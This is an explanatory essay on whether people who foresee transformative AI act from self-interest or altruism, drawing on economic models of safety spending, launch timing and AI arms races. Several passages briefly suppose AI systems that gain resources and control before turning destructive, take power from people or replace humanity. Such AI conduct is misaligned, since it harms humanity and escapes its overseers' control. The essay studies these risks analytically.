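# Would people behave altruistically if they anticipated transformative technology? Self-interest, incentives and the "business as usual" prediction

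## What is the "business as usual" prediction, and what would count against it?

A transformative technology is one that people expect to change the economy or the balance of power at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is now the leading candidate. The business-as-usual prediction is that people who see such a technology coming will respond to ordinary incentives (pay, promotion, reputation, the law, fear for their own safety), as they do with other valuable or dangerous things. Its opponents expect such high stakes to make people more generous, careful or cooperative than usual.

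An engineer at a company building such a technology might think her project has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe that kills most people, quite possibly including her. She has a good salary, colleagues she likes, and shares she will forfeit if she leaves this year. She could resign, use up her standing in the company fighting for more testing, sign a public letter, or keep working and hope the catastrophe doesn't happen. The business-as-usual prediction is that she keeps working, perhaps doing some extra testing where the company rewards it.

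Her estimate is not outlandish. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, quotes Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg putting the probability of human extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%".

### Noticing, believing, acting

The danger will change what the engineer does only if she notices it, believes in it and acts on it, and ordinary incentives can prevent any of these steps. Her company may not assign anyone to look for dangers. If her bonus depends on a launch, she has a reason to accept reassuring arguments. Even if she notices the danger and believes in it, she may be unwilling to make the sacrifices that acting would require. Only this last case is much of a test of motives, because someone who carries on without having heard of the danger may be as altruistic as anyone.

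The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, asked the researcher Jonah Sinick to study past events that resembled the arrival of human-level AI, including the 2008 financial crisis. It published a summary as *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* (2013). No agency was responsible for some of the financial risks, and Sinick suspected an attitude of "that's not my job". Lawrence Summers and others in power disregarded the regulator Brooksley Born's warnings about excessive borrowing. Many people in finance had little reason to act because their pay rewarded extreme risk-taking. Yet the crash also hurt a large share of the powerful, so self-interest should have been enough to prevent it. Sinick called the episode a "small but significant challenge" to the view that policy-makers will cope with AI. That seems about right, given that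 his inquiry was shallow, relied heavily on one book by the economist Alan Blinder, and concerned a loss of money rather than life.

Stefan Schubert (2016), in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, thinks that forecasters predict too many failures of this sort. They extend a trend towards disaster and leave out the efforts people will make to stop it, as Marx did in predicting that the ruling classes would fail to head off a revolution. Schubert expects people to sleepwalk mainly when the disaster comes too fast, it is unclear whether it will come at all, more immediate concerns crowd it out, conflict or free-riding gets in the way, or the problem proves technically harder than it looked. Most of these conditions have little to do with how much people care. His evidence is a handful of remembered cases, and commenters easily supplied counterexamples, such as the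 First World War and the Titanic's shortage of lifeboats. Testing the claim properly would require checking how a representative sample of past warnings turned out, as one commenter suggested.

Katja Grace gives the clearest published answer to how someone could notice, believe and still not act, in AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022). Grace imagines a person who must either deploy the largest AI model to date or try to call the project off. This person believes that at some scale a model will threaten humanity's existence, and puts the odds that this model is the one at 1 in 100. They care a great deal about humanity's future, but less than ten times as much as they care about their career, so they deploy the model because calling a halt would badly damage that career.

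The reasoning fits in one line. Let *p* be the chance that this project is the fatal one, *v* the value of humanity's future to the person, counted in careers, *c* the share of a career that stopping would cost, and *r* the chance that somebody else would do the same thing anyway. Stopping is worth it to them only if

*p* × (1 − *r*) × *v* > *c*

With Grace's numbers, the left side is below 0.1 even when *r* is zero. The engineer, with her 5%, would give up her whole career to stop the project if she valued humanity's future at more than twenty careers. It is hard to believe that most people would value a future with their own children in it at less than that. But if there is a 90% chance that a rival builds the same thing regardless, she has to value the future at more than two hundred careers. Even that assumes her resignation would stop the project, and one engineer's probably wouldn't.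 The argument depends much more on the likelihood of replacement than on any indifference to human survival.

The prediction also depends on an externality, a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people other than the one who acts. Most of the harm from extinction falls on others, so a person deciding alone will take more risk than is good for people as a whole. Customers are in the same position as builders. Grace describes a client who believes that poorly motivated AI lawyers are gradually disempowering humanity but hires one anyway, because it costs $100 rather than the $10,000 a human would charge, and one client's choice makes almost no difference. Grace also argues that in many scenarios the harm comes decades after the decision, and people discount distant benefits to strangers. This argument is weaker the sooner people expect the harm.

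### Who has held it

The prediction has no single founding text. The economist Growiec, in *Existential risk from transformative AI*, uses the phrase "business as usual" for a laissez-faire path on which "overwhelming economic incentives" drive the development of ever more general AI, even though its goals are very unlikely to match human ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a milder version in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), where he says the present world has a "recognizably human distribution of motives", in which many actors care a good deal about money, power, status and comfort, and a few would destroy civilization even if they would suffer greatly themselves. The milder version is the one worth testing, because business as usual includes the kindness people ordinarily show.

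Luke Muehlhauser, then the head of MIRI, made the fullest early argument. He asked whether the world's elites would navigate the creation of AI just fine, and answered "probably not" in *Elites and AI: Stated Opinions* (2013). His reasons were that elites had mishandled the financial crisis, climate change and the Iraq War, that many people who had once thought AI was around the corner had not taken safety very seriously, and that AI might arrive with little warning. He also set out, without endorsing it, an argument for hope whose structure came from Carl Shulman: visible signals will precede AI, elites will respond with safety measures, and the measures will be enough. Selfishness might even help, because an AI disaster would strike the elites themselves, whereas the harms of climate change fall mostly on the poor. Muehlhauser doubted every step of this argument, and put the chance of no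 visible signals above 10%.

Hardly any of the optimists Muehlhauser quoted relied on altruism. Anna Salamon, a MIRI researcher, pointed out that a German atomic bomb would have left somebody better off, whereas if AI runs away and kills everyone "there's nobody who profits". Sinick, more hopeful there than in the study of 2008, argued that even people who care nothing for the far future have a reason to prevent a catastrophe in their own time. Paul Christiano expected economic incentives to solve much of the problem, because the less control people have over their AI systems, the more they gain by improving it. All three expected a good result even with business as usual in people's motives. The cryptographer Wei Dai, a pessimist, thought elites might well break with routine and scramble to slow AI down at the last minute, but probably too late. So if the world copes with a dangerous technology,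 that alone doesn't show that anyone has become less selfish.

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has persistently defended ordinary behaviour as a guide to the future. In Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), Hanson expects "lawful capitalism", in which many organizations supply many AIs. These organizations and their customers would bear most of the harm from mistakes, so the organizations would have good reason to test their AIs. Hanson says economists think the threat of punishment and social disapproval does more than altruism to keep people from robbing or overthrowing one another. He makes an exception for failures that would hurt outsiders more than the firm that caused them, where he thinks the law should extend liability and perhaps require insurance. This is the externality Grace describes, and the exception is very large for extinction because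 nobody would be left to sue.

The "business as usual" prediction rests on extrapolation from the past. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson reasoned that because innovation has mostly come in small steps, the problems of AI would show themselves before it was too late to deal with them. He used the same reasoning to put human-level AI at least a century away, a forecast that progress since then has made very hard to defend. His underlying rule was to think about distant things using concepts that have already "worked well near". He had stated it earlier, in a long debate with MIRI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that also includes the post *Total Tech Wars* (2008). Yudkowsky objected that past data usually fit more than one concept. His objection applies here because "people follow incentives" and "people follow incentives unless they expect everyone to die" fit most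 of economic history equally well, since the exception has so rarely come up.

### What would count against it

Suppose the engineer does do something about the danger. She might be acting from altruism, which means accepting a loss to benefit others without expecting to be fully repaid. She might delay a launch because an accident would ruin the company and her shares with it. That is enlightened self-interest, which means restraint or cooperation that benefits the person who practises it once the long-run effects are counted. She might run a safety test because the law requires one and the fine is large, which is obedience. Or she might sign a letter about the dangers of her own work and then carry on with it, having lost nothing. A newspaper could report any of these as a sign that people in the industry are taking the danger seriously.

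We can distinguish altruism from self-interest by asking what was given up, who gave it up, and whether a selfish person with the same beliefs would have done the same. Beliefs matter because selfish people also want to survive. Suppose the engineer resigns, forfeiting $2 million in shares with no better job waiting. A selfish colleague who shared her 5% estimate would stay, because one resignation barely changes that colleague's own chance of survival. Her resignation is therefore a costly signal, an act that reveals a motive because someone without that motive would not find it worthwhile. If a competitor had already offered her more money, resigning would reveal very little. An executive's decision to cancel a profitable product may also reveal little, because the shareholders may bear the loss while the executive gets the praise.

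The test can't rule out that people are rewarded with esteem or a quiet conscience. It also works much better on action than on inaction, because the engineer who stays may not believe the 5%. Nor does one resignation that involves personal sacrifice refute the prediction, since people leave tobacco companies and arms manufacturers on principle too. Evidence against it would be restraint that requires personal sacrifice, is more common or more demanding than in ordinary dangerous industries, and increases as people come to think the stakes are higher. The ordinary level of such sacrifice isn't high. As Grace notes, few people give away much of what they own to those who are poorer, even though the money would do more good there.

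### Two games

A selfish person's choice often depends on what others do, and game theory is a way to analyze such situations. The economist James Miller, another of the pessimists in *Elites and AI*, imagines the American and Chinese militaries each choosing whether to develop superhuman AI slowly or quickly. Going quickly raises a military's chance of developing it first, but also raises the chance of destroying humanity. The payoffs below are illustrative. The United States' payoff comes first in each pair, and higher is better.

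| | China slow | China fast |
|---|---|---|
| **US slow** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **US fast** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The United States does better by going fast whether China goes slowly (4 against 3) or fast (1 against 0). China faces the same choice, so both go fast and get 1 each, when both could have had 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Both going fast is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own. A country that speeds up while its rival goes slowly gains 1, while the rival loses 3. That loss is an externality, and the table doesn't include the further harm to everyone else on Earth.

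Now suppose, in the spirit of Salamon's remark, that a hasty victory is so likely to destroy the victor that winning alone is worth 2 instead of 4.

| | China slow | China fast |
|---|---|---|
| **US slow** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **US fast** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt or assurance game, in which each player wants to cooperate if the other will and defect if the other won't. It has two Nash equilibria, one where both go slowly and one where both go fast, and which one the players reach depends on what they expect of each other. With these payoffs, going slowly has the higher expected payoff for the United States once it thinks China is more likely than not to do the same.

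Hanson worried about expectations of this kind in 2008. He wrote that a total war over a technology exists "exactly when any substantial group believes it exists", and that it would be far better if firms pursued ordinary profits because they expected other firms to do the same. Yudkowsky replied that expectations can determine the outcome only for some technologies. If progress is smooth, nobody can take everything even if rivals refuse to share, but if it comes in sudden jumps, whoever makes the next discovery may be able to take over the world no matter how cooperative everyone was the day before. Yudkowsky thought that nanotechnology probably lay between these extremes and that AI would advance in sudden jumps.

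It is still disputed whether a race to build AI is more like a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma, and the answer affects what we can infer about a government's motives when it slows down. In the prisoner's dilemma, going slowly lowers a country's payoff by 1 whatever its rival does, so a selfish government would not slow down without a treaty, a penalty or the prospect of a later reward. In the trust dilemma, even a perfectly selfish government would slow down if it trusted its rival to do the same.

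## How much risk would a purely self-interested person accept?

Two purely self-interested people can agree on how dangerous a technology is and still disagree about whether to delay it. A healthy 30-year-old with a good income has a lot to lose and time to wait. A 75-year-old with heart failure may see the same technology as the last chance of a cure. Self-interest can favour caution or haste, depending on what people expect to gain and how long they would live without the technology.

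### Paying for safety

US government agencies value an average American life at about $10 million when they write safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of US GDP per person. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) uses this calculation to model how much a society of selfish people should spend on making AI safer.

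In the model, a typical person divides income between consumption and safety for about ten years. At the end of that time AI either kills everyone or it doesn't, and survivors enjoy the rest of their lives. Safety spending lowers the chance of extinction, though each extra dollar does less than the one before. The best share of income to spend, *s*, satisfies

*s* / (1 − *s*) = *e* × *d* × *L*

Here *e* is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, *d* is the risk of extinction, and *L* is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. A life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption at the American average of $56,000 a year. With a risk of 1% and a deliberately low *e* of 0.01, the right-hand side is 1.8%, so people should spend a little under 2% of GDP.

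Jones's full calculation gives much larger numbers. In his main case, the risk is 1%, spending could remove at most half of it, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Since the inputs are guesses, he also tried 10 million combinations of them, with the initial risk ranging from zero to 2%. The best share averaged 8.1% of GDP when he placed no value on future generations, and 18.4% when he counted one future generation the size of the present one.

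In a third of the combinations, however, the best amount was zero. This happens when the first dollar spent on safety buys less than a dollar's worth of expected life, which is roughly when

*k* × *T* × *w* < 1

where *k* is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, *T* is the number of years available, and *w* is what people would pay to eliminate all the removable risk, in years of GDP. In the main case this is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If spending were a fifth as effective, or the initial risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, the product would fall below 1. A selfish person who thinks the danger is tiny, or that safety research doesn't work, should pay nothing.

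Nobody has measured how much danger a given sum would remove, so Jones lets *k* range from zero to 99%, and his 8.1% partly depends on that range. He cites Covid-19 as a sign that people do pay on this scale. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP by cutting back on activity to avoid a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%, although he doesn't claim this was the right amount.

Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* reaches a similar conclusion for a wider set of dangers. They combine the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years (10% for an AI catastrophe, 3% for an engineered pandemic and 5% for full-scale nuclear war) into a 17% chance of a disaster that kills at least 5 billion people. Spread evenly, that is 1.85% a decade. Since such a disaster would kill at least five people in nine, the average American has about a 1% chance of dying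 in one within ten years, ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

Governments already use cost-benefit analysis to decide how much to spend on preventing ordinary deaths. Shulman and Thornley argue that the same method would justify far more spending on preventing catastrophes, even if future generations didn't matter. They think this argument is better suited to a democracy than one based on the vast number of people who might live in the future, which would require extreme sacrifices from people alive now for minuscule reductions in risk. Their 1% figure is only as reliable as Ord's estimates, and they concede that much of the danger from AI and pandemics may lie more than a decade away.

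### Gambling on a longer life

Jones's spending model takes it for granted that companies will build AI, so it leaves out what people lose by waiting for it. Suppose a person can expect to live another 40 years without advanced AI, or another 400 if it arrives and cures most diseases. If *q* is the chance that it kills them at once, the gamble gives them more expected years whenever

(1 − *q*) × 400 > 40

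which is true for any risk below 90%. Few people value a year of life in the 24th century as much as next year, though, and the limit falls quickly once we allow for that. The table assumes a constant yearly chance of dying, and takes "diminishing returns" to mean that a life must be four times as long to be twice as good.

| How the person values future years | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
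| All years count equally | 90% |
| Diminishing returns to a longer life | 68% |
| Each year counts 3% less than the one before | 41% |
| Both | 23% |

Even 23% is an enormous risk, and it is justified entirely by the hope of a longer life. Under common economic assumptions, the hope of getting rich justifies much less, as Jones (2023) had already shown in *The A.I. Dilemma*. He asked what one-off risk of extinction people should accept so that consumption could grow by 10% a year instead of 2%. The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If every doubling of consumption adds the same satisfaction, they should accept a risk of about 35%. If the value falls faster, as economists more often assume, they should accept only 2% to 5%. Satisfaction then has a ceiling, so even infinite wealth would justify a risk of only 3% to 7%.

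If AI also brought medical progress that halved the yearly death rate, and so doubled life expectancy from 100 years to 200, the acceptable risk would rise to between 26% and 29%. Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, as someone who cares only about their own survival would. A comfortable, selfish person should therefore accept large risks to live longer, but only small ones to become richer.

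Jones's model does not include the option of waiting for AI to become safer. Houlden (2024) added it in an extension of *The AI Dilemma*, and a correction to the code in August 2025 showed that a pause is worthwhile in some cases. Bostrom (2026) makes waiting the main subject of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares humanity to a heart patient who will die without a dangerous operation but might do better to wait for a more skilful surgeon. He assumes that if superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, went well, it would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of 1,400 years. On this assumption, launching it immediately gives people more expected years of life than never launching it, provided the risk of universal death is below 97%. If success added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

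Waiting helps because researchers can use the time to reduce the risk, but some people die in the meantime. Rearranged, Bostrom's formula gives the risk at which it is no longer worth waiting:

(*m* − *n*) / (*m* + *g*)

where *m* is a person's yearly chance of dying without superintelligence, *n* is the same chance after a successful launch, and *g* is the yearly rate at which research reduces the risk. Bostrom sets *m* at 2.5%, to match a life expectancy of 40 years, and *n* at 0.07%. If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, people should launch once it is down to 19%. In the tables of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, that means a wait of eight months if the risk starts at 20%, and nine years if it starts at 50%. Discounting future years at 3% lengthens these waits to 2.6 and 11.3 years. Bostrom also expects safety research to go fastest once the system exists and researchers can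 test it, so he favours hurrying to that point and then pausing for a few months or years before release.

The 2.5% annual chance of dying is too high, which makes rushing look better than it is. Most people with 40 years left are very unlikely to die soon, but Bostrom gives them the same chance of dying every year. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is about 0.75% of the world's population a year. At that rate, the formula gives an acceptable risk of 6% instead of 19%, and people facing a 50% risk would want to wait well over a decade.

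Under the formula, the risk a self-interested person should accept also depends heavily on age. A 30-year-old American has roughly a 0.15% chance of dying this year, and should want to wait while the risk is above about 1%. A 75-year-old, with a chance nearer 3.5%, should want to launch once the risk is below about 25%. Bostrom also argues, in general terms, that older people have more reason to hurry, and adds that poor and miserable people do too because they have less to lose.

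Bostrom admits that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. He allows for this with a modest degree of diminishing returns, taken from health economics. But someone with those preferences and 40 years left would accept a 40% chance of immediate death to double them, or about 17% after discounting at 3% a year. Few healthy people seem likely to take either bet. To show that old people value staying alive, Bostrom also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or more, in which over two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study also suggests that some of the people with the most to gain from haste would be reluctant to bet the time they have left.

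In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom imagines asking people what chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000. He thinks most would refuse even 1%, but offers no survey to support this. Jan Kulveit, commenting on the online version of Bostrom's paper, objected that counting years of life leaves out much of what ordinary people want, such as happy lives for their children, a world that doesn't end, and a world they can understand. Bostrom replied that concern for children does favour waiting, but concern for ageing parents favours hurrying. Another commenter said that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have staked everything on a slim hope of immortality. That goes too far, because even in Bostrom's simplest model a gamble isn't worth taking if its chance of success is below about 3%.

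*Possible Divergence in AGI Risk Tolerance between Selfish and Altruistic agents* describes a 55-year-old who can have human-level AI today with a 50% risk of extinction, or in 70 years with a 1% risk. Someone that age would die before the 70 years passed, so accepting the 50% risk may be in their self-interest, although it would be abhorrent to anyone who cares about all the people who might live in the future. A commenter replied that the real divide is between people who give great weight to the distant future and people who don't.

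The commenter has a point, because the case for haste can be altruistic too. In every year of delay, people die of diseases that AI might have cured, so someone who cares more about living strangers than about people not yet born may want to hurry. They can also question the usual argument for delay, that extinction would destroy an enormous future. If AIs replaced humanity and built their own civilization, the value of that future would be lost only if their lives were worth much less than human ones, which is plausible but unproven. Jones found that giving the future more weight can push the acceptable risk above 90% if AI lengthens life, because future generations would also live longer. So an executive who presses for speed isn't necessarily selfish, and a young executive may ask for a delay out of self-interest.

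### One person's loss and everyone else's

So far the person deciding has counted only their own death. At $10 million per life, a 1% risk of death costs them $100,000, but the same risk to all 8 billion people costs $800 trillion, about seven times the world's yearly output. The $10 million figure is American, and people in poorer countries pay much less for safety because they have less money. But even at $1 million per life, the total would be $80 trillion, without counting anyone not yet born. A selfish executive who expected to make $1 million from a launch with a 1% risk would go through with it, because they would come out $900,000 ahead.

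The engineer with the 5% estimate and $2 million in shares is in a similar position. If she values her life at $10 million, removing a 5% risk of death is worth $500,000 to her. Even if her resignation were certain to stop the project, she would stay and keep her shares unless she valued her life at more than $40 million. She might well value it that highly, because the $10 million figure comes from choices about very small risks, and people want disproportionately more compensation for large ones. Still, the example shows why Salamon's remark that nobody profits if AI kills everyone is little comfort. Nobody knows before the launch whether it will, and the people deciding can expect to profit from the gamble.

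The same gap limits what we can infer about behaviour from Jones's 8%. His selfish citizens spend that much because they all pay together. In the main case, the first dollar spent on safety yields about three dollars' worth of expected life, but the benefit is spread over the whole population. An American who paid alone would get back about a hundred-millionth of a dollar. A selfish person could therefore vote for a large safety tax but give nothing to safety research. Jones says the actions of AI companies have "huge externalities", and asks whether governments should tax AI chips and spend the money on safety.

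Katja Grace's account for AI Impacts of why people might knowingly deploy a system that could cause extinction also rests on this gap. In her example, a client saves $9,900 by hiring an AI lawyer instead of a human one. At $10 million a life, the saving is worth it to the client if that one decision raises their own chance of death by less than about 1 in 1,000. Counting everyone's lives, it is worth it only if the decision raises the chance of extinction by less than about 1 in 8 trillion. The range between those thresholds is wide, so a choice can be good for the client and terrible for the world.

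Grace also imagines an AI that pursues coal mining aggressively. It could make money for a mining company for years, and become destructive to the company's owners and everyone else only after gaining enough resources and control. The company might use it even if it knew this in advance. Many people also say they don't intrinsically care whether humanity exists in the long run, so they would weigh only the losses to themselves and the people they know.

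People have even less reason to refuse when they expect others to go ahead, as with an engineer whose rivals would build the same thing anyway. Grace concludes that knowing about an extinction risk is unlikely to reliably remove the economic incentive to deploy. This is a weaker claim than saying that people will always deploy.

Haggstrom raises the same problem when he complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. A sick 75-year-old may be right to accept a 25% risk for herself, but a launch would impose it on every 30-year-old too. Haggstrom thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence.

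*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) found that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept more. Safety research can backfire when the people deciding are selfish. Suppose a company's owners would accept a 20% risk of death but their system carries a 30% risk, so they leave it switched off. A new safety technique then halves the risk to 15%. The owners launch the system, and everyone else faces a 15% chance of death that they would not have faced without the new technique.

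## Is a race to a dangerous technology a prisoner's dilemma?

A company with the world's only superintelligence project could wait until the risk fell to a level its owners would accept. If a rival were close behind, the same owners might launch much sooner, because they could lose the race by waiting. How much sooner depends on how bad they think losing would be compared with a disaster.

### Cutting corners to win

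*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that most later work builds on. In it, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability between zero and a maximum, μ, with every value equally likely. It then chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

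Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the other teams. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The maximum capability, μ, matters because a team can gain at most one point by abandoning precautions. If μ is 10, capability almost always determines which team wins, but if μ is 0.5, a mediocre team can win by being reckless.

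Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth in 2013, when researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. If all *n* teams choose the same safety level, each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety level by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than losing. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the loss:

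*s* × *e* / μ = 1 / *n*, which gives *s* = μ / (*e* × *n*)

or complete safety if that comes to more than 1. With μ at 2, two bitter enemies (*e* = 1) take no risk at all, but five choose a safety level of 0.4 and face a 60% chance of disaster. Extra teams make things worse because each team is less likely to win, and so has less reason to care how safe its own AI would be.

All five teams would be better off if everyone took full precautions, because each would have an expected payoff of 0.2 rather than the equilibrium payoff of 0.08. But if the other four took full precautions, the fifth would gain by taking slightly fewer. The race therefore has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, except that each team chooses how many precautions to take instead of choosing between two options.

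Information makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows only its own capability takes more risk the weaker it is, because it can win only against even weaker rivals. When two bitter enemies compete and μ is 2, each sets its safety level to half its capability. The stronger team still wins, so most of the danger comes from cases where even the stronger team is weak.

If everyone's capability is public, the danger depends on how far ahead the leader is. A bitter enemy in second place will keep cutting its precautions as long as it can overtake the leader with any chance of success. The leader has to cut precautions too, until the runner-up could pass it only by taking none. A leader 0.3 points ahead therefore ends up with a safety level of 0.3 and a 70% chance of disaster.

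The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these chances of disaster when μ is 2:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

But extra teams can reduce the danger when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, because at least one team is likely to be strong. With an enmity of 0.5 and μ at 5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. When both skill and enmity matter little, making every team's capability public can also be safer than having each team know only its own.

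The high risk estimates come mostly from setting enmity at 1, which means that a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If the step down from defeat to disaster is instead nine times as large as the step from victory to defeat, enmity is 0.1. The risk with five teams then falls from 60% or more to between 0% and 12%, depending on what the teams know. Even in this model, people who are afraid of dying race much less, although someone always builds the AI.

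### When disaster ruins the winner too

Many people who favour speed think holding back is too risky for anyone. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that any arms control agreement on superintelligence would be extremely unstable, because a country could easily break out of it and being a few months behind might mean being behind for good. Hunter Ash, a writer who says he is as far from an AI safety advocate as possible, argued in 2026 that nuclear deterrence is a poor precedent because a country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, whereas building a superintelligence and using it would be the same act. He thought a country that held back would lose unless the chance of doom was "well north of 50%".

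Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, answers this kind of argument by adding a risk of destruction to an ordinary arms race. In the ordinary race, a side loses 1 by building weapons, and a side that builds alone takes 10 from its rival. Building is then the better choice whatever the other side does. Grace adds a chance that if anyone builds, everything is destroyed and both sides lose 10. When that chance is 50%, building alone is worth −1 on average, so a side that expects its rival to hold back should hold back too. A side that expects its rival to build should still build, because it would get −6 on average instead of −10.

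With these payoffs, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when the chance of destruction is below 45% and a trust dilemma between 45% and 90%. Above 90%, neither side would build, regardless of what the other did. But Grace chose the numbers for illustration, and they make extinction no worse than losing everything to a rival. If extinction were a loss of 100 for each side instead of 10, the game would become a trust dilemma at 8%.

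Grace also describes a case where racing is a mistake even against a rival who is certain to race. Each side divides its effort between speed and safety, and half of any safety work also benefits the other side. An AI that nobody has made safe has only a 7% chance of causing doom. The rival puts everything into speed and is somewhat more likely to misuse a victory. The best reply is still to put everything into safety and give up any chance of winning, because that makes the rival's AI much safer. This works only if the rival uses the safety research, which a rival in a hurry might not do. Grace says her models are flawed and small changes in the assumptions can reverse the answer.

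A simple formula for when the game changes appears in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher who posts on the forum LessWrong as ikaxas. Let *W* be the value of winning safely, *D* the cost of a disaster, and *p* the chance that the winner loses control of its AI. If neither side builds, nothing changes and both get 0. Against a rival that has paused, racing is worth (1 − *p*)*W* − *pD*, so it pays only if

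*p* < *W* / (*W* + *D*)

If a disaster is as bad as winning is good, the limit is 50%, which is roughly Ash's figure. The limit falls to 10% if a disaster is nine times as bad, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad. Since Elon Musk and Anthropic's Dario Amodei have both put the risk at 10% or more, ikaxas concludes that an agreement should be possible by the companies' own estimates.

That conclusion depends on how *D* compares with *W*. A commenter on the essay pointed out that the hope of a much longer life could make *W* enormous for an individual leader. The reply was that governments don't think about life extension when they make these decisions, though the heads of AI companies might.

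The formula doesn't include how bad it would be to lose to a rival. However bad that is, a country has no reason to race against a rival that it knows has stopped, provided *p* is above the limit. The harm from defeat matters when the country isn't sure that its rival will pause. Suppose winning is worth 1, defeat −1 and disaster −9. At a 10% risk of disaster, the country should pause only if it is certain that its rival will too. At a 20% risk, it should pause if it thinks its rival is at least 44% likely to pause. If defeat is worth −3 instead, that minimum rises to 62%. Aschenbrenner's fear of a secret breakout is therefore a good reason to want strict inspections, but it doesn't turn the game into a prisoner's dilemma.

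### Does racing serve anyone's interest?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) assumes, as advocates of a race do, that the first state to develop superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage and that states care above all about their own survival. It argues that a nuclear-armed rival that saw such a project nearing completion would then have good reason to attack it, even at the risk of war. If the rival could steal the system instead, the lead would disappear. An AI that could defeat any army would also be the most dangerous thing to lose control of, and the sudden jump in ability needed for such an advantage would leave little time to learn how to control it. Even if the United States kept control, the few people in charge of the AI would have so much power that American democracy might not survive.

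Katzke and Futerman therefore describe a trust dilemma, in which each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and its rival gets 0. A state should then hold back if it thinks there is more than a 1 in 9 chance that its rival will. This supports their claim that even far from perfect inspections could be good enough. But the payoffs are assumptions. If racing alone were worth 9, the threshold would rise to 1 in 2, and if it were worth 11, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma.

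They also give an example in which racing is rational. The United States is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will go ahead, with a result just as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about national survival will take the 10% risk. It would hold back if a treaty brought the chance of China going ahead below 10%, or if it expected China to keep control of its AI and thought extinction more than twice as bad as Chinese domination.

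Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, go further and argue that racing is in nobody's self-interest, not even the likely winner's. They start with the prisoner's dilemma that they think advocates of racing have in mind and revise it in three steps.

| One side's payoff | Advocates' view | After counting the dangers of haste | After doubting the prize | After adding the gains from cooperation |
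|---|---|---|---|---|
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only its rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The dangers of racing include preventive war, misuse, and AI systems taking power from people. Racing also leaves less time for safety research. If AI advances twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next replaces it. They doubt that the winner could dominate everyone else, because rivals could steal or copy the leading system, or sabotage the project.

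After the first two changes, racing is still never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races. The game becomes a trust dilemma only at the last step, when Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5. They don't reduce the payoff for racing alone, although haste is dangerous in that case too. If they took off the same 1 point, racing alone would be worth 2 and mutual restraint would still be worth 3, so the game would be a trust dilemma without any gains from cooperation.

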